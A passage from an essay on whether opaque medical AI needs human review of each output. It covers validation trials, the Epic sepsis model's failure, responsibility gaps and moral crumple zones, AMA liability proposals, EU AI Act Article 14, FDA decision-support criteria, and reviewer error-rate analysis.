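Critics of black boxes tend to overlook how often a convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent the disease. Researchers stopped the trial early because the treated group had more lung cancer and more deaths. If good explanations can be this wrong, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it may be harming patients for little benefit.

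London asks for more than high accuracy. Developers should name the uses for which they have validated a system, much as a drug's label lists its indications. They should test it on data from varied settings, find the conditions in which it fails, compare it with current care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and keep auditing it after release. Few AI products meet all of these requirements.

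In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski argue that trials work for drugs despite doctors' ignorance of mechanisms, not because of it, so similar ignorance about AI does not guarantee that trials will work for AI. They still use the comparison as a guide to research. On their account, a drug trial provides information about the dose, timing, patients and other treatments with which a drug works, and a doctor then judges whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial. An AI system would need a comparable record of its intended users, its hardware, the source and quality of its input data, and the purpose for which developers measured its performance. Without this record, a hospital might know that a system worked elsewhere but be unable to tell whether it will work locally.

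Researchers have begun to run such trials. Ratti and Zuchowski cite one that randomly assigned 80,033 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI cut the radiologists' workload significantly. Radiologists still helped read the AI group's scans, so the trial is evidence for using AI as an aid, not for letting it act alone.

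### Computational reliabilism

London's argument leaves open what makes it reasonable to believe an output nobody can trace. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a theory called computational reliabilism: a doctor may believe an output if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If *T* means that the program's next results are trustworthy, the theory says

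P(*T* | the process is reliable) > P(*T* | the earlier results were right by luck)

This inequality is modest. It does not say how probable *T* must be before a doctor gives the dose, or how to distinguish a reliable program from a lucky one. For that, Durán and Jongsma rely on four indicators:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
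- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of how they built the model;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, meaning specialists' judgement of the system and its results.

Only the third is a track record in the ordinary sense. Partial insight into how the system works can also strengthen the case, but they don't think it is enough alone, since a tool that explains a black box may be just as opaque.

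Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses an example to show why accuracy is not enough for reliability. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggested that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no grounds for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their facial features. He defines reliability as a tendency to be right across the appropriate range of cases, including those that have not yet come up, and treats past successes as only part of the evidence for it.

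This brings computational reliabilism closer to premise 2 than it first appears. Someone has to know enough about the subject to see that a high score might have nothing to do with what the system is supposed to detect. That was easy with criminal faces, but it is much harder with a scan when nobody knows what the network is responding to.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while another might wait for symptoms to avoid the drugs' side effects. The prediction does not determine which doctor is right, so Durán and Jongsma want to keep humans in the loop. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI. It similarly treats reliability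 as giving "defeasible" reasons, which further information can outweigh.

The best-known defenders of trust in black boxes reject premise 2 but accept something close to the argument's conclusion, because treatment involves a choice between values. That choice doesn't always require a person to approve each case. For example, a doctor and patient who agree on a blood-sugar target and an acceptable risk of low blood sugar have made much of the choice before the first dose.

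### Do critics hold machines to a higher standard?

*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (Rowe, 2026) points out that nobody warns patients away from family doctors, although estimates put diagnostic error at 10–15%. *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (London) argues that clinicians routinely overestimate their own predictions and undervalue the statistical methods that often outperform them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that the same double standard applies to explanations. A doctor's reasons for a decision may have been made up afterwards, yet nobody demands an account of what happened in the doctor's brain.

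Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent. Hill objects that the worry is about the kind of opacity, not the amount. Because AI is opaque in a different way from people, experience with human error is a poor guide to AI.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of machines. One is that engineers can redesign them. Before a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, a control system pushed its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Once investigators knew this, Boeing could change the design, which nobody can do with a pilot's brain. A model's mistake can also affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because hundreds of hospitals may run the same model and repeat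 the mistake on the same kind of patient.

These points justify testing AI more thoroughly than individual doctors and investigating its failures in more depth, but they do not show that it must make fewer errors than the care it replaces. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that it can be right to use an AI that makes slightly more errors. A cheaper system frees money for other patients, and a faster one may find a deadly disease while doctors can still treat it. They compare the AI with the best clinician who is reasonably available, which is sensible, since the best clinician in the country cannot see everyone. The saving justifies the extra errors only if it produces a greater medical benefit elsewhere. Even then, average accuracy may hide a group of patients for whom the AI does far worse.

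### Updates, drift and shortcuts

Critics of the drug analogy point out that a developer can alter a program overnight, while a lithium tablet has the same chemistry every year. Developers can largely remove this problem by freezing a version, testing it, and treating later changes as changes to the product. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) expects the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a developer sets out future modifications in advance, to make it easier to release adaptive systems safely. The objection is strongest for a product built on a language model that another company hosts and revises, because the maker may not control when the product's behaviour changes.

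Freezing the software does not freeze the patients. Suppose cases come in several kinds, where kind *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the total and the system is right on a fraction *r*ₖ of them. Its overall reliability is

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …

Suppose the system is right on 98% of typical cases and 60% of unusual ones. In a test where 5% of cases are unusual, *R* is about 96%. At a specialist hospital where 40% are unusual, it is only about 83%. Drug trials have the same problem because they often leave out older or sicker patients. The remedy in both cases is to report results by group, so that a hospital can estimate *R* for its own patients.

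That remedy fails when the *r* values change. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a hypothetical model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell, which became less common as the virus mutated. People who knew that the model relied on those symptoms could have predicted the problem, while others would have discovered it only after the model made errors. The pandemic caused similar trouble for real systems. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 patients were setting off too many false ones.

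A model can also be right for a reason that holds only in the setting where developers trained it. Zhu and colleagues mention COVID-19 models that learned from features such as the patient's position in the scanner rather than from the disease. Testing on more scans from the same hospitals would not expose this shortcut, because it works on those scans too.

The drug analogy is weakest when we compare the evidence for drugs with the evidence for AI. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so a difference in outcomes must come from the treatment (or from luck, which a large trial makes unlikely). Much of the evidence for medical AI comes instead from running a model on stored records and counting correct answers. This shows that the model's output correlates with the right answer in those records, but not that patients do better when a hospital acts on the output. London's argument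 supports AI that has passed a randomised trial, and supporters of autonomy cannot use it to defend AI that has passed only a test on stored records.

### Two failures and what followed

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics. A neural network did best. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the network gave the patient who died the higher risk 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned it too. They judged the network unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression (Caruana, 2017).

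About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an accurate model that people could read. In that model, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to protect patients, presumably because patients with these conditions got care quickly too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s network had probably learned this as well. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-learning program happened not to produce rules about those conditions. The newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on this kind of healthcare data, so in this case hospitals no longer have to choose between accuracy and readability.

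London reads the case differently. The prediction was correct given the care that asthma patients received, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who should receive that care. London proposes validating the model for the exact decision a hospital wants to use it for.

This identifies the problem well, but the proposed solution can put patients at risk. To validate the network for admissions, researchers would have had to let it send patients home, and they might have discovered its flaw through the deaths of people with asthma. Reading the rule carried no such risk. Testing is a safer substitute for understanding when a failed test does little harm.

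The Epic sepsis score was secret rather than hard to read, and it failed for other reasons. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, where it scored 0.63 on the 0.5-to-1 scale. Epic's own documents and related studies gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

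Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The score flagged 22 of these, missed 44, and raised about 160 false alarms. Many of the patients with sepsis it flagged were already getting treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the score flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition of when it began. A reliability figure means little without a definition of a correct prediction.

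In 2022 Epic overhauled the score, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to retrain it on their own patients. A second Michigan study of the original version, published in 2024, showed how much the score had depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, it ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. For predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%. For those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

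Both sides can use this case. The developer's good results did not predict how well the score would work elsewhere, which fits premise 2. But outsiders discovered the failure by testing the score, without seeing its weights. The problem was that hospitals adopted the score before anyone independent had tested it.

### Systems that already act alone

Regulators have nevertheless let some AI act without a person reviewing each case. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera, and the software interprets the images without needing a doctor. It then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in a year, or reports that the images are not good enough.

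Abràmoff and colleagues ran the main trial at ten US primary care sites. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and compared IDx-DR's results with those of an independent reading centre that used more detailed imaging. They decided before the trial that the software had to catch at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of the others (its specificity). Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, and it gave a result for 96% of patients.

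It therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease, which would be alarming in a test for heart attacks. But retinopathy usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result repeat the test after a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. The network was also partly understood, because its designers built separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages.

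A diabetic eye test that Google tried in Thailand rejected about a fifth of the images that nurses took in the first months, often because of poor lighting, and those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues attribute the programme's failure partly to low-quality images and weak local infrastructure. The strict image requirements kept the system within its tested conditions, but they also left many patients without the quick answer it was supposed to give.

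ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, has an even narrower task. It issues reports only on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to radiologists. In 2023 Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged 72.3%. For critical abnormalities the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. Because it required high confidence, it could report only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays by itself, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. The study used past images, so the results did not affect any patient's care.

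UpDoc's software is a bigger step because it changes treatment. In June the company announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026). The system can adjust insulin within a physician's limits, arrange a follow-up test and record what it did. The announcement gives no error rates. UpDoc's founders had earlier run a randomised trial at Stanford that compared a voice assistant on a smart speaker with usual care in 32 adults. The median time to reach a suitable dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it. This is a large benefit, but the trial was too small to detect rare and dangerous errors, and it tested an earlier product.

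Each of these systems answers a narrow question chosen by its developer, and people decided in advance what it may do with the answer. Full understanding is not why any of them is allowed to act alone. IDx-DR and ChestLink also pass doubtful or abnormal cases to a specialist, and when they do so unnecessarily, the result is usually lost time rather than harm to the patient. UpDoc's mistakes can be more dangerous because an insulin overdose can kill within hours, so the physician's limits matter more than the system's average accuracy.

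### Why a landing has clearer limits than a conversation

Premise 2 is therefore too strong as stated. Good results show how an opaque system will probably perform in the next case if that case falls within the tested conditions and someone can tell that it does. Automatic landing meets both requirements. The crew can compare the crosswind and other conditions with the tested limits beforehand, and can land manually or climb away if a reading is outside them.

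IDx-DR's limits are of this sort, because a clinic can check a patient's age, medical history and camera model without knowing whether the patient has retinopathy. A developer could also restrict a chatbot to uncomplicated headaches. But if someone reports a headache that has lasted two days, that restriction can't be applied before the diagnosis, because the diagnosis has to establish whether the headache is uncomplicated or a sign of bleeding in the brain.

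The inputs are also much harder to check. Patients describe symptoms in their own words and leave out things that seem irrelevant. Each reply affects the next question, so an early misunderstanding can determine which facts come up. No test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, and two that look alike may differ in an important detail.

The obstacle is knowing whether a system is reliable in a particular case, not poor average performance. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cites experiments in which a language model outperformed physicians at several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including second opinions on emergency cases. But Greengrass also warns that a fluent rationale does not show that anyone has validated the model for a case like the present one. Zhu and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, a New York City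 chatbot that gave people wrong legal advice because it could not detect its own uncertainty. A system can hand over to a person when its confidence is low, but that helps only if its confidence predicts its errors well.

Developers can avoid some of this by limiting what the system does rather than what patients may say to it. UpDoc's patients can presumably phrase things however they like, since the physician's limits apply to the insulin dose. Greengrass recommends a related safeguard for diagnosis, so that an AI's wrong suggestion cannot by itself rule out other diagnoses or trigger a consequential action. That works when a clinician reviews the suggestion before it reaches the patient. A chatbot that advises patients directly has no dose to limit, and its advice alone can be fatal if it tells someone with a brain haemorrhage that the headache can wait until Monday.

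## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what the law requires

Suppose a patient with a brain haemorrhage dies after a chatbot advises waiting until Monday. The family will want to know who was responsible, and they can't learn that from the chatbot's good average record. Under premise 3, someone must answer for such an error, which could be a reason for human validation even if the AI outperformed every doctor.

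Answering for an error can mean taking the blame, paying for the harm, or explaining what happened and preventing a repeat. Only blame requires that someone acted badly. An insurer can pay without having done anything wrong, and a hospital director can explain an error that was nobody's fault.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing enough to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control, or passes it to an operator along with the instructions. A machine that learns may follow rules that no one wrote or can predict, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be blamed. It isn't appropriate to blame the machine either. Matthias thought society could not realistically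 give up such machines, and so would be left with harms for which it could fairly blame nobody.

This argument is weaker when the system has been well tested. IDx-DR's makers could not have predicted which patients their eye test would miss, but they knew from the trial that it would miss about one in eight people with the disease. People can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing who will be harmed, as a drug company is when it sells a medicine with a known side effect. A hospital can also be responsible for choosing to use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested.

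An AI may harm a patient even if the developer tested it thoroughly, the hospital followed the instructions and the physician read with care, which can leave a gap in responsibility. Medicine already has such cases, as when a patient has a rare reaction to a properly prescribed drug. Doctors do not usually conclude that they should have withheld the drug from everyone. John Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because they spare people the guilt of choosing between terrible options.

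Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

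An insulin program would meet the tracking condition if it cut the dose when a patient began having low blood sugar at night, because preventing such episodes is one of the clinician's reasons for the treatment. A program that kept average blood sugar on target by causing dangerous lows would fail. The pneumonia network that treated asthma as protective would also fail if a hospital let it decide admissions. Opacity makes such failures harder to discover.

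Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a person to approve each output, and approving every output is not enough to meet both. A physician who sets the insulin limits and understands how the program behaves within them could satisfy the tracing condition without seeing any individual dose. A nurse who approves every dose without understanding the program would not satisfy it.

### Two hundred signatures a day

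The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that having a nominal human controller can worsen how blame is assigned. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish describes people who take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, although they had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but that meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

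*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving the final decision to a person can therefore protect a company in court, even if that person could not have caught the error.

Suppose a physician signs off 200 AI recommendations for repeat prescriptions in the two hours a clinic sets aside each day, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The AI is wrong in 2% of cases, or four times a day, and the physician catches three of the four errors. The fourth is a full dose of dabigatran, a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient whose latest blood test shows that the kidneys are failing. The patient has a serious bleed.

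Taken alone, this looks like plain negligence, since the blood test was in the record and would have taken seconds to read. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that malpractice law usually depends on fault, and that courts rely on experts to say whether a clinician met the accepted standard of care. Those experts would study one record, knowing that this case went wrong, while the physician saw 200 records that looked much alike.

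The AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility better. Kallur reports that it bases each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The developer could have made the software block the drug whenever kidney function fell below a set level. The physician had the final authority but the least chance to use it well, because the clinic chose the workload and knew how little time it allowed. Spending five minutes on each recommendation would take nearly 17 hours a day, the work of two full-time physicians.

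The physician may still deserve some blame. Someone who knows that 36 seconds is too short, and signs anyway, helps the clinic pretend that it does a proper check. They could refuse or complain, though an employee may find that hard. If the clinic had allowed five minutes and the physician had ignored the blood test, most people would think it fair to blame the physician.

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a very similar clinic, which makes its physicians "controllers" of an accurate AI and then gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker than examining. They warn that such physicians may become what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs to the hospital or the manufacturer. They recommend training physicians and giving them enough time to evaluate the AI's outputs. They expect less from explanations, which physicians cannot always use effectively.

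Elish's objection shows that a clinic cannot meet its own responsibility by putting someone's name on the form, but it is not a reason to abolish the review. The physician stopped three errors that day, and without the review all four would have reached patients. We would need evidence to know how often real reviewers do this well.

### Liability, insurance and the AMA's proposals

In its 2026 proposals, the AMA tries to keep physicians in charge of clinical AI while limiting their liability for its mistakes. In June, AMA delegates adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the association will help write standards for validating and explaining decision-support tools and press for audits, including when a developer changes the model or its training data.

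In an autumn brief on liability, the AMA proposed distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticised vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses.

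In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital or insurer that requires physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation.

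There is a good reason for this last protection. If a physician overrules an AI that later turns out to have been right, the patient's lawyer will cite the AI's recommendation. A physician who fears that will tend to agree with the AI, and a reviewer who cannot safely disagree is a weak check. But a law that protected physicians whether they followed the AI or rejected it would give them less reason to review carefully. The AMA would also be claiming the final decision for physicians while shifting much of the liability to others. Those two positions are compatible if the protection covers only defects that a careful physician could not have detected. In the dabigatran case, lawyers would presumably argue over whether a 36-second review counted as using the product as intended.

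The AMA represents physicians, and the other parties also favour rules that suit them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring that isn't based on a product's actual risk.

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes. The directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it when it appears likely. A company that sells an opaque system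 therefore bears more of the risk that nobody can explain what went wrong.

Liability can also be settled before anything goes wrong. The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for its system's errors and took out malpractice insurance, so a misdiagnosed patient has someone to sue even though no doctor reviewed the images. If premiums rise with claims, insurance also gives a developer some reason to improve. Another option is a no-fault fund like the one the US Congress created for vaccine injuries in 1986, which is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Such a fund could compensate patients in cases where Matthias finds nobody to blame.

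A named person at the hospital could explain an error to the family and stop the next one, which compensation does not do. That person would need access to the records and the power to suspend the system, but would not need to have approved the output beforehand.

Another reason to involve a person would apply even if the AI were more accurate. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that human oversight helps keep decisions in line with patients' preferences and values, which AI systems often overlook. An AI might estimate an 85-year-old patient's risks of stroke and bleeding perfectly without accounting for which one the patient fears more. This is a strong reason to talk with the patient before treatment starts and whenever their wishes change, but a much weaker reason to have a physician sign every refill.

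### What patients should be told

The AMA's 2023 principles called for disclosure when AI directly affects a patient's care, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *AMA unveils ethical framework for healthcare AI*. Patients seem to care especially about the human role. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, cites polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review.

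A patient who reads "a physician has reviewed this prescription" will probably picture someone studying the record, not someone with 36 seconds to review it. A fair notice would state that an AI recommended the renewal, what the physician checked, and whom to contact about a problem. It would also tell the patient if no one had checked the individual case.

A notice should not become another way to shift blame. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an AI's advice to a patient any less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA acknowledges in the paper that some users may be unable to spot a wrong output and may be harmed by relying on it. Telling these patients to be careful does not give them a way to check the output.

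### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment and certain listed uses, such as the triage of emergency patients. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so most medical AI has the later date. Hospitals may need the extra time. The paper *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), written before the postponement, cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

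Article 14(1) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (Article 14(2)). Under Article 14(3), it must also be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

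The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies each clause to the clinic with 200 prescriptions a day.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it may mishandle kidney results, and notice if such errors become more frequent |
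| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep in mind, after 150 correct recommendations, that the next may be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "safe to renew" takes the latest blood test into account |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Refuse the dabigatran renewal |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt all dabigatran renewals without leaving patients short of medicine |

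The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm each output, and it does not apply to medicine. Giorgetti and colleagues read the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decision support and giving physicians an oversight role. They are right, but a human on the loop can provide that oversight. The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate, and Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *Balancing Innovation and Control*. They accept that checking every output is not always practical or necessary. But they go further than Article 14 by calling for a clinician to verify AI responses where the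 stakes are high, as in diagnosis, triage and treatment.

Article 14 also sets no limit on workload, so a physician who is fully aware of automation bias can still have only 36 seconds. Article 26 offers better protection because it requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support, which arguably includes time. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

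### The American test

US federal law approaches human review from another direction. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
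- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. To help professionals review recommendations independently, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's methods, the data behind it and its validation results. The professional should also see which patient information is missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criteria, because the professional may not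 have time to review its recommendations.

Software that fails this test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its developer must satisfy the FDA's requirements for its level of risk. IDx-DR and UpDoc went through FDA review, and neither needs a clinician to approve each output. Federal law thus treats a clinician's review as a partial substitute for the FDA's. Cognizant notes that hospitals used the Epic sepsis score as decision support without FDA clearance, so the main safeguards were each hospital's own checks and its clinicians' judgement.

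The FDA may change how it examines the systems it does regulate. In an August discussion paper, it considers assessing generative AI somewhat as hospitals assess and credential physicians, grading risk by the system's autonomy and the harm an error could do. According to Mondaq, the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the discussion paper is not binding.

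Some states have gone further than the federal government in protecting human judgement. KFF reports that eight states passed laws this year limiting health insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone. A California law that is not yet in force will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians using AI keep their independent judgement. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that hospitals and clinics there, not just developers, will answer for AI used in patient care. A workgroup convened by the Federation of State Medical Boards is developing recommendations for state boards on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no physician supervision.

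### Can an opaque model meet either standard?

An opaque model can probably comply with Article 14. Clause 4(a) calls for an understanding of the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which is close to the operational understanding that pilots need and can come from careful testing. Clause 4(c) requires correct interpretation of the output, but not knowledge of the computation behind it. A narrow system with tested limits could satisfy both clauses. Compliance would be much harder for a general chatbot, because nobody can confidently list its limitations or easily recognise when a conversation has crossed one.

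The US test looks stricter, but whether a large neural network can pass it depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. None can pass if it means the computation that produced the recommendation, because no clinician can review billions of calculations, but some can if it means the supporting facts and evidence. A language model might advise a lower dose of dabigatran and show the patient's kidney blood test and the relevant passage from the drug's label. The physician could check both and decide whether the advice followed from them, much as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. The model's stated reasons might not match its internal computation, but the physician would be relying on the label and the blood test.

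The FDA's recommendations fit this second reading better, because they cover methods, data and validation but do not require a trace of each computation. Under this reading, opacity matters less than whether a clinician can check the answer independently. A language model that cites a guideline might pass, while a simple linear score with 5,000 inputs would fail because a clinician could not feasibly compare them all with the patient's record.

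Even then, the test covers only what the software enables a clinician to do, not whether the clinician does it. A developer could avoid FDA review by supplying the label, the blood test and a clear account of the software's methods. If the clinic then allowed only 36 seconds for each recommendation, neither the regulator nor the physician would have properly examined the advice before it reached the patient.

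## How well people catch an AI's errors

More than 36 seconds per prescription would help only if people with enough time are good at finding an AI's mistakes, as premise 4 assumes. They also have to avoid adding mistakes of their own, which count for more as the AI gets better. Let *e* again be the AI's error rate, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one (called *c* and *w* earlier). Review reduces the number of errors only if

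*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

The threshold for this reviewer is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. If the AI errs less often than that, patients will suffer fewer errors without the review. A reviewer who approves everything has *d* = *f* = 0, so their review takes time but changes nothing.

When an AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, review can still be worthwhile if it stops the worst errors. In 10,000 outputs from the AI that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer removes 120 errors and adds 294. Ignoring its cost, the review is therefore worthwhile if the average error removed would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as the average error added. This is plausible if the reviewer stops insulin overdoses and occasionally delays a harmless refill.

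Reviewers aren't necessarily better at catching the most serious errors. *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* found that reviewers' main failure was accepting the models' output too readily. Misplaced trust or distrust was nearly three times as common on the five points that mattered most for safety.

### Seven studies that reveal both rates

Most studies report only overall accuracy, which hides *d* and *f*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected seven clinical studies with more detailed records. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. The published counts are enough to calculate the figures below.

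| Task | AI's error rate (*e*) | Wrong outputs corrected (*d*) | Right outputs overturned (*f*) | Break-even *e* | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 25% | 22.1% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 19.7% |
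| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 14% | 15.8% |
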